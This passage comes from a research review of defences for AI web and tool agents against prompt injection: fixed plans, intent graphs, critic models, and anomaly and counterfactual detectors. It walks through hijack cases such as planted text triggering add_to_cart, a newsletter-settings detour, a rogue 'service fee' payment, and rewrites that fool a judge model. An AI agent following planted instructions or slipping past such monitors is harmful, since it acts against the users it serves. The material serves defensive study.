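Clicks also make it hard to use CaMeL's rules about data. A rule that emails may go only to trusted recipients works because `send_email` has a recipient that the interpreter can check. The interpreter can't check a click in the same way unless it can identify what is under the pointer. Foerster and colleagues therefore left such rules out of their system.

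In *Position: Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026) argue against building programs from clicks, on both security and planning grounds. The security problem is that fixing the program in advance doesn't fix what a click will do. Clicks also make a planner "near-sighted", because many buttons appear only after the agent has pressed others. A program made of clicks has to allow for every screen that might appear, whereas one made of operations such as "search the catalogue" only has to handle the results.

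### Named operations for websites

In a paper that first appeared in May 2026, Piet and colleagues argue that web agents should normally plan first, and that websites need to offer typed operations to make this practical. A typed operation specifies what kind of information it takes and returns, such as a date or a price. The planner also needs to know what the operation changes on the site. For instance, `get_reviews` should only fetch reviews.

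Named operations don't protect a reactive agent by themselves. Piet and colleagues describe an agent that calls `get_reviews` to summarise reviews, reads text planted in one of them, and then calls `add_to_cart`. Both operations work as documented. The agent is protected only if its program was complete before the reviews arrived.

Some sites already have suitable operations. For others, a developer could write functions that click through the site automatically. The developer chooses the click targets in advance, so no model has to pick coordinates from a page that may contain an attacker's content.

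This means the user also has to trust the functions. If a developer uses a language model to explore the site and write them, planted text on the site could influence the code. For example, a `get_reviews` function might secretly send data elsewhere, and so would every later program that used it. Piet and colleagues recommend checking that each function makes only the requests it is supposed to make, but say that doing this for many changing websites is an unsolved problem.

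The right level of detail is also hard to choose. A general `click` function is too vague to help, while a single `checkout` function could hide decisions about delivery and payment that the user would want to make.

Six people reviewed 860 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark with simulated shops, forums and other sites, to see whether someone could write the program for each task in advance, using only the request and a complete set of operations. No task needed a new plan partway through. For 699 tasks (81%), the program wouldn't need a language model while running. The other 161 needed a quarantined model to interpret text, for example to judge whether a review was negative.

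This was a judgement about what would be possible, and no agent attempted the tasks. Existing sites are also far from offering every operation needed. WebArena's forum offers only 16 operations through its own programming interface, enough for 33% of the forum tasks. Piet and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is missing website interfaces, not a need to react to each page. Benchmark tasks have to be clear enough to mark, so I think they probably include fewer open-ended requests than real users make.

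Jiang, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Web Agents Should Use Typed Actions Instead of Click-Based Browsing*, propose something very similar, which they call web verbs. They are mainly concerned with reliability and cost. One of their verbs, `get_direction`, takes a starting point and a destination, enters them in Google Maps, selects driving, and reads the time, distance and route from the page. A verb can also include conditions that must hold before and after it runs.

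In one example, a user visiting Anchorage wants hotels ranked by their total distance from a set of museums. The agent using verbs wrote a short program that added up the distances for each hotel. A browser agent using clicks never did the calculation. Jiang and colleagues built verbs for more than ten websites and report that all their test tasks, more than 100 in total, succeeded, though they developed the verbs and the tasks as part of the same prototype.

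Their proposal is more flexible than Piet and colleagues' because the agent may make a new plan or go back to clicking if a verb fails. This makes the agent more likely to finish the task, but if it reads the page before deciding what to do next, planted text can influence its actions again.

### A working system

By November 2026, an overlapping group had built an agent of the kind Piet and colleagues recommended. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent, called Baya. The group prepared the operations for four WebArena sites by hand, starting with each site's own interface and adding automated browser functions where that was not enough. GitLab alone has 1,028 operations, so the planner searches a short catalogue and looks up details only for the operations it might need.

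The planner writes a Python program and tests it on made-up responses, without internet access. A separate process then runs the program on the live site. If the program fails, the planner can revise it up to three times, using error messages that mustn't contain any content from the site. For example, a message may report that an operation needs a quantity, but it can't include a product description.

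Chow and colleagues compared Baya with two reactive agents. One could use only the browser, while the other could also use the operations prepared for Baya. Each figure for completed tasks and attacks is an average over three models:

| Agent | User tasks completed | Attacks that influenced the agent's actions | Time per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baya | 77.8% | 0% | 327 seconds | $0.70 |
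| Reactive, with browser and named operations | 66.7% | 16.2% | 87 seconds | $0.34 |
| Reactive, with browser only | 55.1% | 25.5% | 60 seconds | $0.16 |

The paper calls the figures in the third column attack success rates, but they count attacks that got the agent to take a step towards the attacker's goal. No attack fully reached that goal in 11 of the 12 combinations of reactive agent, model and site, and 5.6% did in the other one. Baya's 0% is expected from its design, since the planted text had no way to add a step. The attacks did not test whether someone could feed Baya false values, which Chow and colleagues leave outside their security goals.

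More surprisingly, Baya completed more of the users' tasks than the reactive agents. Access to named operations explains only part of this, because one of the reactive agents had it too. Baya's lead over the better reactive agent ranged from 22.9 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 2.4 with GPT-5.6 Luna. Chow and colleagues suggest that language models are good at writing complete programs and that mixing clicks and operations gives a reactive agent more ways to go wrong.

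Named operations could also make a task harder. A person can reorder an item by clicking "Reorder" in the order history, but Baya had to find the customer's number, identify the item, create a new cart, fill in the delivery and payment details, and submit the order.

Baya's advantage didn't always hold during attacks. On the forum, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Baya completed 61.1% of the users' tasks, while the two reactive agents completed 91.7% and 100%. In this test, the attacks never influenced the reactive agent that had the named operations.

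An earlier version of Baya wrote its plans as structured lists of operations, with conditions and loops but no general-purpose code. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, its average success rate across the four sites was 66.9%, compared with 82.4% for the version that writes Python. In 616 of 627 runs, no language model saw any content from the site while the program was running.

These results come from 581 single-site tasks. Chow and colleagues left out all 31 tasks that involved more than one site, so the results provide little evidence about a job like the shop order, which also needs a calendar. The time and cost figures exclude the work of preparing the operations, which someone would have to repeat whenever a site changed enough to break them.

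### Tasks that depend on what the page says

One objection to planning first is that people often use an agent because they don't know what they will find. A user might ask it to read the day's emails and carry out the requests in them, or to follow a courier's instructions for rearranging a delivery. The planner can't plan these steps in advance because they are in the untrusted text, which it can't read.

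Foerster and colleagues accept that this is a fundamental limit, but argue that fewer tasks depend on page content than seem to. A planner doesn't need to know what the screen will look like if it can list the likely possibilities and prepare a branch for each. Their success on OSWorld partly supports this, but a route through an unfamiliar website is still hard to predict. On drugs.com, the natural products page was under "browse drugs by category", within the section for drugs and medications, and the site's search results didn't mention it by name. Foerster and colleagues had to add general advice about exploring websites to the planner's instructions.

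Piet and colleagues reply that uncertainty about values is different from uncertainty about steps. An agent asked to buy the cheapest suitable headphones doesn't know which pair it will buy, but it knows that it will search, compare and add one pair to the cart. The WebArena analysis suggests that the steps of many requests can be known in advance like this. They also acknowledge that a fixed program can fail where a reactive agent would easily recover. If a user types "furnture", the program may search for the misspelled word, find nothing and stop, while a reactive agent would probably notice the mistake and try again.

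Some of these failures are avoidable. The planner can ask the user about unclear requests before it reads anything, or include a second search in case the first finds nothing. If a problem arises that the program doesn't cover, Piet and colleagues suggest three safe responses. The agent can stop and explain the problem, or write a new program using only trusted information such as an error code. It can also switch to reactive mode if the user agrees, but with fewer privileges, such as read-only access to pages. Switching automatically, with full privileges, would let planted text steer the agent as before.

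They still prefer reactive agents for websites that change often, tasks that involve a lot of exploration, and work across many sites. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026), which compares planning strategies, similarly finds that planning everything in advance works best on highly structured, uniform sites, such as business software and standard online shops.

Under Chow and colleagues' approach, the agent would show the courier's instructions to the user, wait for a new request, and write a new plan from that request. This keeps the page from directly controlling the agent, but the user now has to judge whether the instructions are genuine. Willison's worry about approval requests applies here too, since someone who wanted the agent to save them time may just tell it to go ahead.

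## Checking each action against an expected graph

Separate software can hold an agent to the user's request by checking each action before it happens, while still letting the agent react to each page. Several recent systems put such a check between the model and its tools, and compare each proposed action with an expectation derived from the request. In one respect this is closer to control-flow integrity (CFI) than a fixed plan is, because a CFI check only decides whether a program may take its next step and doesn't choose the step.

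*Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (Alam, Islam and colleagues, 2026) takes its name from CFI but checks a single request to a model, not the sequence of actions that follows. It ranks the parts of the request, with system instructions highest, followed by the developer's instructions, the user's and any retrieved documents. A filter blocks or cleans the request if a lower-ranked part contains wording typical of an attempt to override a higher one. The filter caught all 100 attacks in the researchers' own test set and left all 50 harmless requests alone. Alam and colleagues describe CFI as an inspiration, not as a theory they have transferred to prompts.

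### The newsletter detour under two sets of labels

Whether a graph can catch a detour depends on what its labels describe. In the shop example, the agent looks up an order and enters the delivery date in a calendar. Suppose the labels are the browser commands "navigate", "read", "click" and "type". Without an attack, the run uses six transitions:

- navigate → read
- read → click
- click → read
- read → navigate
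- click → type
- type → click

Now suppose planted text gets the agent to visit the account settings after it reads the order page. The agent clicks a link, reads the settings page, clicks the newsletter option, reads the page again and navigates to the calendar. All of these transitions are already in the graph, so the check allows the whole detour. It can't ban "read → click" without also blocking the user's task.

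If the labels describe effects instead, the graph for the same request runs from "open order list" to "open order", "open calendar" and "create event". The two graphs treat the detour very differently:

| Part of the detour | With command labels | With effect labels |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the settings | read → click → read (permitted) | open order → open account settings (rejected) |
| Changing the newsletter option | read → click → read (permitted) | open account settings → change newsletter setting (rejected) |
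| Going on to the calendar | read → navigate (permitted) | change newsletter setting → open calendar (rejected) |

In practice, the check would stop the agent at the first row, before it reached the settings page.

The command graph is coarse in the same way as the loose versions of CFI that Göktaş and colleagues bypassed. Four labels make only 16 ordered pairs, and this short task already needs six of them. A longer task might need most of the others, and the graph would then permit almost any sequence.

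Effect labels are harder to produce. The name of a tool like `change_newsletter_setting` already serves as a label, but for a click, the system has to infer what the link or button does, and much of the evidence is on the page itself. A fine-grained graph can also block legitimate steps. If the shop keeps its order history inside the account settings, an agent doing its job has to open those settings too.

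### A fast path and a second judge

*SIEVE* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sends unexpected steps to a second check. Before the agent starts, a language model writes an "intent graph" from the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools. Each node is an expected tool call, and the edges show which calls depend on which. The graph also records where each parameter should come from: the user's request, a particular field in an earlier result, or an earlier result as a whole if the model can't predict which part the agent will need.

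Suppose the shop and the calendar have named tools, and the user has specified a title for the calendar event. SIEVE would handle a hijacked run roughly like this:

1. The agent asks to list the orders. Exactly one unfinished node matches, and nothing else has to happen first. Ordinary code approves the call without consulting a model.
2. The agent asks to open an order. The order number should come from the list, but the planner couldn't know which entry would be the right one. The code marks the call "unresolved" and sends it to a judge, which is another language model.
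3. Planted text leads the agent to ask for a change to the newsletter setting. No node matches, so the code marks the call as a "deviation" and sends it to the judge.
4. If the judge blocks that call, the agent receives a hint that directs it back to the user's task. It then asks to create the calendar event. The code approves if the title matches the request and the date matches the delivery date in the order.

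The judge scores how necessary the action is for the user's task, given the run so far. SIEVE combines that score with three simpler ones:

S = 0.7c + 0.1r + 0.1p + 0.1(1 − d)

Here c is the judge's score, r measures how closely the agent's stated reason resembles the user's request, p is the reliability of the source, and d is the risk of the tool, each between 0 and 1. SIEVE approves the action if S is at least 0.8, blocks it if S is 0.5 or less, and otherwise asks the user. The terms for r, p and d add at most 0.3 to S, so SIEVE always blocks an action with a judge's score of 0.28 and automatically approves one only if the judge's score is above 0.71.

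On the AgentDojo benchmark, SIEVE cut the average attack success rate from 12.0% to 0.3% with DeepSeek-V3.1. Without attacks, the agent completed 87.6% of the users' tasks, compared with 89.7% when it had no defence.

Liang and colleagues also used AgentLure, a benchmark in which the agent must infer from what it reads which action the user needs. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, attack success fell from 33.1% to 5.9%, while task completion without attacks fell only from 100% to 97.5%.

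SIEVE depends heavily on the judge. On AgentLure tasks without attacks, it consulted the judge 2.05 times per task, compared with 3.60 times for a version that sent the judge every monitored action, so the fast path settled fewer than half of these actions. On AgentDojo with Kimi K2, removing the judge's score from the formula raised attack success from 0.5% to 5.0% and lowered utility under attack from 82.5% to 66.5%.

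This dependence matters because the judge sees evidence from the run, and text planted there could change its verdict. To test this, Liang and colleagues gave another model the scoring policy and had it rewrite each attack once. Attack success on AgentLure rose from 5.9% to 7.5%. The increase is small, but an attacker who could keep rewriting would probably do better.

The graph is also less fixed than in CFI, because SIEVE adds an unexpected action to it if the judge or the user approves that action. Page text can't edit the graph directly, but it could change it indirectly by getting the judge to approve an action. A version that never updated its graph had a similar attack success rate and lost only about two percentage points of utility under attack, so the updates don't seem essential.

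### A graph that can grow only by reading

*IPIGuard* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) stays closer to a fully fixed plan. A language model writes a tool-dependency graph before the agent reads any outside data. The agent then works through the graph in order, filling in missing values as results arrive. It may add calls, but only ones that read information.

In the shop task, the agent could add a call to read the courier's tracking page but not one to change the newsletter setting, so the detour would fail even if no judge recognised it as an attack.

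An and colleagues consider extra reading safe even if planted text prompted it. They note that AgentDojo counts some visits to an attacker's website as successful attacks, and argue that these visits do no real harm. Their argument is less convincing for a browser agent, because the address it requests can carry private data, such as the leaked account number in Dongol's example.

The graph alone also can't stop an attack that uses a tool the user's task already needs. If the user wants to pay a bill, the attacker may only need to change the recipient. IPIGuard therefore prompts the agent to turn any instruction it finds in earlier results into a separate call, then returns a fake confirmation without executing the call. The agent then tends to treat the instruction as finished and fill in the values the user wanted. With GPT-4o-mini, this lowered the success rate of AgentDojo's strongest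 attack from 4.8% to 0.6%.

IPIGuard reduced the average success rate of four kinds of attack on AgentDojo from 13.2% to 0.7%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 67.0% of users' tasks with IPIGuard and 68.0% with no defence. It used about twice as many tokens with IPIGuard.

The results were much worse when Liang and colleagues ran IPIGuard on AgentLure. It had the lowest attack success rate of the defences they compared, 2.8%, but the agent completed only 42.5% of users' tasks even without attacks. On this benchmark, the right action often depends on something the agent reads during the task, and IPIGuard can add an action mid-task only if the action just reads information. An and colleagues accept this limit, saying users shouldn't ask an agent to do things like read a to-do list and pay the bills on it, because such requests expose the agent to injection.

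The limit also affects how the planner writes the graph. IPIGuard prompts its planner to include every tool that might provide relevant information, since the agent may not be able to add tools later. SIEVE prompts its planner to use as few calls as possible, because a step missing from the graph can still go to the judge.

### Tracing an action back to its cause

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentArmor*, don't predict the agent's steps at all. Their system builds a program dependence graph from the run itself. In ordinary software, this kind of graph shows which earlier steps determined whether a later one ran, and which supplied its values. AgentArmor applies the idea as follows:

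1. It records the user's request, the agent's proposed calls and the results of earlier calls.
2. A language model infers which earlier text led the agent to choose a tool and which text supplied each parameter.
3. A registry adds what each tool reads and changes. Copying a code repository, for example, creates a folder that may not appear in the tool's output.
4. Each node receives a type that includes its confidentiality (how secret it is) and its integrity (how far the system trusts it). A node with several sources takes the highest confidentiality and the lowest integrity among them.
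5. A type checker rejects the run if untrusted data influences something that requires trusted data, or if confidential data flows somewhere less protected.

For the newsletter detour, the graph should show that the shop's page, not the user's request, led to the settings change. If the page has low integrity and the settings tool requires high integrity, the change fails the check. This works even if no one anticipated the detour, but it depends on the language model correctly identifying the cause. The model has to read the planted text to do so, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that its mistakes could let attacks through.

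On AgentDojo, AgentArmor reduced attack success from 41% to 3%, while task completion without attacks fell from 73% to 72%. Wang and colleagues emphasise task completion without attacks because AgentArmor rejects the whole run when it detects a violation. In the shop example, the newsletter setting would stay unchanged, but the user wouldn't get a calendar entry either.

The check took about 21 seconds, compared with 11 for Progent, a defence that restricts an agent's tools through written policies. Building the graph took about 70% of AgentArmor's time.

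### When the graph is wrong

The main results for the three systems are:

| System | Benchmark | Attack success, without and with the system | User tasks completed without attacks, without and with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIEVE | AgentDojo | 12.0% → 0.3% | 89.7% → 87.6% |
| IPIGuard | AgentDojo | 13.2% → 0.7% | 68.0% → 67.0% |
| AgentArmor | AgentDojo | 41% → 3% | 73% → 72% |
| SIEVE | AgentLure | 33.1% → 5.9% | 100% → 97.5% |
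| IPIGuard | AgentLure | 33.1% → 2.8% | 100% → 42.5% |

The AgentDojo rows come from different models and sets of attacks, so they don't show which system is best. The AgentLure rows are directly comparable.

All three systems use a language model to produce the graph, a large departure from ordinary CFI. A CFI tool that is unsure where a call leads can allow every plausible destination to avoid stopping legitimate runs. A language model has no similar way to cover everything a user's request might require, so its graph can easily be too strict in one place and too loose in another.

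If the graph leaves out a necessary step, SIEVE can ask its judge or the user, while IPIGuard can add the step only if it involves reading. An unnecessary step in the graph is more dangerous. For example, if SIEVE's planner misread the request and included a change to the account settings, the fast path could approve that change without further review. AgentArmor can instead infer the wrong cause for an action, which can stop a legitimate run or make an attack look like something the user requested.

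Some requests give a planner very little information about the task. Liang and colleagues examined all 19 attacks that beat SIEVE on AgentLure. In each case, the user had asked the agent to carry out a task described in an outside source, and the attacker had replaced the description. One user asked the agent to follow the action item in a calendar event. The altered event contained an instruction to send a budget file to an outsider, and the judge approved the action. SIEVE had no copy of the original event for comparison.

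AgentArmor has the same weakness when a user tells the agent to follow the instructions in a file. Wang and colleagues offer a setting that forbids this. It catches more attacks but also stops more legitimate tasks.

A person can write the rules instead. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a gate that applies such rules to every call that could change something. The gate checks whether each important value comes from a source with the authority to set it, and whether trusted code has approved the call's exact effect. It also requires permission to make the call at that point in the run. The permission covers one specific action, and the gate uses it up before the action takes place.

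In 400 tests with a coding agent, no unauthorised action got past the gate, and the agent completed 231 tasks safely. The remaining runs included 73 in which the system couldn't parse the agent's output and 61 in which the proposed effect had no authorisation. The first audit of the human-written policies, which covered 24 kinds of endpoint, found 18 problems, half of them high-severity. They included approvals expressed in ordinary language and effects that the policies did not cover.

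Checking an action's exact effects, where possible, solves the label problem. Before an agent changes a code repository, trusted software can calculate which files the change will affect. It is hard to see how software could do the same for a click on an unfamiliar website, where the result may depend on code on the site's servers.

### What a shadow stack would protect

For an agent that keeps reacting to pages, the nearest equivalent of a shadow stack would be a record of the user's goal and the next unfinished step, stored where page text couldn't alter it. After dealing with an interruption such as a cookie notice, the agent would have to resume from this record.

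When the newsletter detour begins, the record shows that the agent has found the delivery date and should enter it in the calendar next. The agent changes the newsletter setting and then opens the calendar, so it has returned to the right step and the check passes.

A check like this would catch only an agent that didn't return to its original task. On WebTrap's long tasks, it would have missed at least 60 of the 72 runs in which the agent completed the attacker's goal.

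In this respect, a mid-task hijack resembles an indirect call redirected to the wrong function, which a shadow stack also misses, more than it resembles a corrupted return. The check has to test the detour itself, ideally when the agent leaves the order page for the settings.

A protected record still helps against repeated actions. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a user asks an agent to pay a bill, and an attacker plants text requesting an additional "service fee" to another account. Both payments use the same tool, so a graph that only permits or forbids payments would allow both. SIEVE marks a step as complete once the agent has taken it, so a second payment no longer matches and goes to the judge. Santos-Grueiro's single-use permissions have a similar effect. Neither record would help by itself if the false payment replaced the real one, because the agent would still make only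 one payment.

### Chrome's checks on actions and sites

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes the User Alignment Critic, a second Gemini model that Google added to Chrome to decide whether each proposed action serves the user's goal. If the critic vetoes an action, the main model receives feedback and tries again. After repeated failures, the main model can hand control back to the user.

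The critic has no graph. It resembles SIEVE's judge, except that it checks every action and receives only metadata about it, not unfiltered web content. This makes it harder for a page to influence the critic, but it brings back the problem of labels. Metadata that described a click as "open account settings" would probably be enough for the critic to reject the newsletter detour, but coordinates alone wouldn't be. Parker doesn't specify which details the critic receives.

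Chrome also limits which sites (technically "origins", which are slightly narrower) the agent can use. In the full design, a gating function that isn't exposed to untrusted web content sorts relevant sites into those the agent may only read and those where it may also click and type. This amounts to a graph with sites as its labels. The limit wouldn't stop the newsletter detour, which stays on the shop's site. But it could stop a detour like WebTrap's, in which the agent leaves a travel site for GitLab, provided the gating function classifies GitLab as irrelevant.

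The first version tracked only the sites where the agent could both read and act. This may help explain why Roesner and Kohlbrenner found early in 2026 that Chrome's agent could read content embedded from other sites. The separate list of readable sites is meant to hide such content unless it is relevant to the task. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) also concludes that the browser's existing separation between sites is not enough once an agent can carry data across them.

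Some of Chrome's checks depend on fixed rules. One limits the web addresses that the model generates to known public ones, since a new address could carry private data. Another requires the user to confirm before the agent visits listed sensitive sites, such as banks. The agent also asks before signing in with a saved password, and tries to pause before purchases, messages and other consequential actions. Changing a newsletter setting might not seem consequential enough to trigger a pause.

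By August 2026, the design had changed little in outline. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) lists the critic, limits on sites, and pauses for human approval as parts of auto browse, Chrome's feature for automating tasks. Chrome's history also marks pages the agent visited in the background, which could help a user discover a detour later. Berschadski doesn't say whether Chrome now keeps the separate list of readable sites. Neither account includes attack success rates, so it is unclear how many hijacks the critic prevents.

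### Tests with attacks that resume the user's task

One of AgentDojo's standard attacks asks the agent to do the attacker's task first and then carry on with the user's. This is close to a mid-task hijack, and both Liang and colleagues and An and colleagues tested their systems against it. They reported attack success and utility under attack separately. They did not report how often an agent achieved both goals in the same run, but their figures put limits on that rate.

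With no defence, an agent using DeepSeek-V3.2 completed the attacker's goal in 42.7% of attacked runs and the user's task in 62.8%. These add up to 105.5%, so the agent must have done both in at least 5.5% of runs, and could have done both in up to 42.7%. With SIEVE, the agent completed the attacker's goal in 0.7% of runs, so at most 0.7% could have been complete mid-task hijacks. The same upper limit for GPT-4o-mini is 0.6% with IPIGuard and 27.2% with no defence.

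These are good results against a known attack with a fixed form. They don't show how well the systems would work against WebTrap, which Liu and colleagues didn't test against this kind of check. Actions are also easier to check in AgentDojo than in a browser, because each one comes with a tool name such as `send_money`, while a click on a button has no such label.

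## Detecting a detour from the agent's behaviour

SIEVE and IPIGuard depend on a language model to predict the steps of a task before the agent starts. A detector can instead check the run itself for signs that something other than the user's request is directing the agent. This approach doesn't require predicting the right steps, but it works only if detours differ reliably from ordinary work.

### Monitors for ordinary programs

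Security researchers built detectors of this kind for ordinary programs nine years before the first paper on control-flow integrity. The detectors monitored system calls, which are requests a program makes to the operating system, such as to open a file or start another program. A hijacked program can do little damage without making system calls.

*A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996) defined a program's normal behaviour by short sequences of system calls. The method slides a window along the record of a normal run and notes which calls follow each call, and at what distance. It then counts mismatches in later runs. In the paper's worked example, changing one call in a sequence of eight causes four mismatches out of a possible 18.

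The main tests of the method used sendmail, a program that delivers email. A set of 112 messages, covering as many normal variations as possible, produced more than 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 entries in the list of normal patterns. Other programs differed clearly from sendmail when compared with this list, and the method detected several common attacks on sendmail itself.

Such a list can leave out legitimate behaviour that didn't occur during the recording. Wagner and Dean (2001), in *Intrusion detection via static analysis*, instead derived the model from the program, much as a CFI tool builds a control-flow graph. This kind of model includes every path through the code, so a legitimate run shouldn't raise an alarm, but it may also allow some paths that no real run would take.

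An attacker who knows what counts as normal can try to imitate it. In *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (2002), Wagner and Soto introduced the mimicry attack, which disguises an intrusion so that the monitor doesn't detect it, and used it to break one published detector. Imitation is easier when a monitor records little detail. Forrest and colleagues' method, for example, records that a program opened a file but not which file, so opening a font and opening a list of passwords look the same.

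A browser agent's detour looks normal in a record of its commands alone, so a useful detector also has to take into account what the agent read and what its actions were for.

### Labelling each step of a run

Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026), in *DriftNet*, trained a small model to read the log of an agent's run and label every step. For each step, the log contains the tool the agent used, its stated reasoning, the values it passed to the tool and the result. There are four labels: benign, injection point (the step whose result contains the planted text), hijacked, and resisted (the agent read planted text but didn't act on it). If the shop and the calendar had named tools, the correct labels for the newsletter detour would be:

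| Step | Label |
|---|---|
| List the orders | Benign |
| Open the order, whose page contains planted text | Injection point |
| Open the account settings | Hijacked |
| Change the newsletter setting | Hijacked |
| Create the calendar event | Benign |

Pinjari and Saint-Germain use the term partial hijack for cases where the agent follows the attacker for one or two steps and then goes back to the user's task. This is close to a mid-task hijack, but it doesn't require the agent to finish either goal. In delayed execution, the agent continues with the user's task for a while after reading the planted text, takes one hijacked step and then returns to it.

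DriftNet uses an existing language encoder to turn the text of each step into 768 numbers. It adds four numbers about whether the action involves email or web addresses, and whether these lie outside the user's known contacts and organisation. A neural network with fewer than two million parameters then labels each step and the run as a whole. It processes all the steps together, so later steps can affect an earlier step's label. DriftNet needs only the log, so it works with any company's model, but it can't block actions because it labels them after the agent has taken them.

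The data consists of 12,536 synthetic runs from an earlier project by the same researchers. A Llama model wrote all the runs, in which agents handle email, banking, web, coding and medical tasks. Pinjari and Saint-Germain tested DriftNet on 1,722 of them, with types of task that weren't in the training data.

DriftNet scored an F1 of 0.983. F1 combines recall, the share of hijacked runs that a detector catches, with precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. For comparison, the researchers trained a much simpler "surface baseline" on six features of each run, including its length, the number of outside recipients and the number of suspicious keywords. The two detectors caught these shares of the hijacked runs:

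| Pattern | Test runs | Surface baseline | DriftNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step after the injection serves the attacker | 450 | 90.2% | 99.8% |
| Partial hijack | 208 | 11.1% | 98.6% |
| Delayed execution | 117 | 17.1% | 93.2% |

The baseline missed most of the runs in which the agent returned to its task, and DriftNet caught nearly all of them. Pinjari and Saint-Germain credit this to DriftNet reading the steps as a sequence. That is probably part of the reason, but DriftNet also has the full text of each step, which the baseline lacks, so the comparison doesn't show how much the order of the steps matters.

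DriftNet rarely raised false alarms. It flagged eight of 525 ordinary harmless runs (1.5%) and none of the 218 runs in which the agent resisted an injection. It also flagged six of 204 "hard negatives" (2.9%), which are harmless runs that resemble attacks, such as one in which the agent handles a genuine security warning.

The researchers warn that a pattern in the data could inflate these results. Each synthetic run takes place in an invented world with its own user, company and contacts, and runs from the same world tend to belong to the same category. Looking up the most common category for each world correctly classifies 86.9% of test runs as hijacked or not, compared with 55.0% for always guessing the more common answer. DriftNet reads the names and addresses in the text, so it could have learned this shortcut.

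Pinjari and Saint-Germain argue that the shortcut can't explain the step labels, because the world alone doesn't indicate where in a run the attack began. DriftNet found the exact injection point in 98.7% of hijacked runs, so it must have learned something about the steps. Still, finding the injection point is easier for a model that already rates an attack as likely.

The runs were also only three to 11 steps long, shorter than the average hijacked WebTrap run. DriftNet's performance on real agents' logs is unknown.

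### False alarms when hijacks are rare

Nearly half of the test runs contained a successful attack. Hijacks are presumably much rarer on the open web, so an alarm there would be much more likely to be false.

Suppose one run in 10,000 contains a partial hijack and DriftNet performs as well as it did in the test. A million runs then include 100 hijacks, of which DriftNet catches about 99. If it wrongly flags 2.9% of the 999,900 harmless runs, it also raises about 29,000 false alarms.

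The 2.9% rate is too pessimistic for this calculation because it comes from runs that the researchers chose for their resemblance to attacks. The 1.5% rate for ordinary harmless runs is more suitable:

| False-alarm rate | Hijacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9% | 99 | 28,997 | 0.34% |
| 1.5% | 99 | 14,999 | 0.65% |

Even with the lower rate, someone would have to examine about 150 alarms for every real hijack. In general, if p is the share of runs with a hijack, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

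rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

When p is very small, f matters much more than r. Catching all 100 hijacks instead of 99 would hardly change the share of alarms that are real, but halving the false-alarm rate would nearly double it. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 10,000. Showing with 95% confidence that a detector was that good would take roughly 30,000 harmless runs without a false alarm.

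The figure of one hijack in 10,000 runs is an assumption. On a site that an attacker had filled with planted text, one run in 100 might contain a hijack. About 40% of alarms would then be real at the 1.5% rate.

How much the false alarms matter also depends on the response to them. A company that investigated every alarm by hand would soon give up, but an extra question to the user in 1.5% of runs might be acceptable. DriftNet's step labels could help, because many alarms that point to the same web page would be stronger evidence than one.

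### Re-running the agent to find the cause

AgentArmor asks a language model to infer which text led to an action. Three other systems test this instead by changing part of what the agent has read, asking it again for its next action, and seeing whether the answer changes. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that its method doesn't ask the agent for its reasons because a hijacked model can invent a justification for what it is doing.

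| System | User's request in the re-run | Page content in the re-run | Sign of a hijack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MELON | A neutral task | Unchanged | The agent proposes the same action again |
| AttriGuard | Unchanged | A less forceful version | The action disappears |
| AgentSentry | Both the original and a substitute | Both the original and a cleaned version | The action disappears once the suspicious text is gone |

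The re-runs only propose actions and don't execute them. This matters for a browser agent because a test that clicked "buy" a second time would be worse than no test.

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is based on the idea that a hijacked agent's next action depends less on the user's request and more on the planted text. In the shop example, MELON would give a copy of the agent the order page and a neutral task, such as summarising it. If both the original agent and the copy propose changing the newsletter setting, the user's request can't be the reason. If the original proposes a calendar event and the copy only writes a summary, MELON lets the action through.

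The copy doesn't have the user's task, so it may reach the attacker's step before the original. MELON therefore stores every action the copy proposes and compares each new action by the original with the whole list. It also matches actions that are similar but not identical, because two runs may word the same email differently.

With GPT-4o on the AgentDojo benchmark, MELON cut the average attack success rate from 16.06% to 0.24%. It also stopped nine of 97 harmless tasks, a false-alarm rate of 9.28%. In all nine, the user had told the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues reasonably argue that these are real security risks, but the user's task still doesn't get done. MELON ends the whole run when it detects an attack and roughly doubles the cost of using the model.

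Zhu and colleagues also examined 66 attacks that got past MELON. In 73% of them, the attacker wanted the agent to tell the user something, such as a recommendation to buy an expensive product. MELON missed these attacks because it checks only tool calls.

AttriGuard does the opposite, keeping the user's request and changing the page. An auxiliary model rewrites the page's text so that it keeps the facts but sounds less like an instruction, for example by turning direct commands into reports of what the page contains. The re-run also keeps the agent's earlier actions the same, so that small differences don't build up into a completely different route. If the agent no longer proposes an action in the re-run, AttriGuard blocks that action and tells the agent to continue with the user's task. The user could therefore still get the calendar entry after the newsletter detour.

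He et al. report that no standard attack on AgentDojo succeeded against AttriGuard, whereas 16.89% succeeded against undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash and 15.48% against undefended Llama 3.3 70B. They excluded 62 of the 944 attack cases because either the attack needed only a text reply or the user had handed the decision to untrusted content. CaMeL's fixed plans also stopped every attack, but when no attack was present, the Gemini agent completed only 38.0% of users' tasks with CaMeL, compared with 67.4% with AttriGuard.

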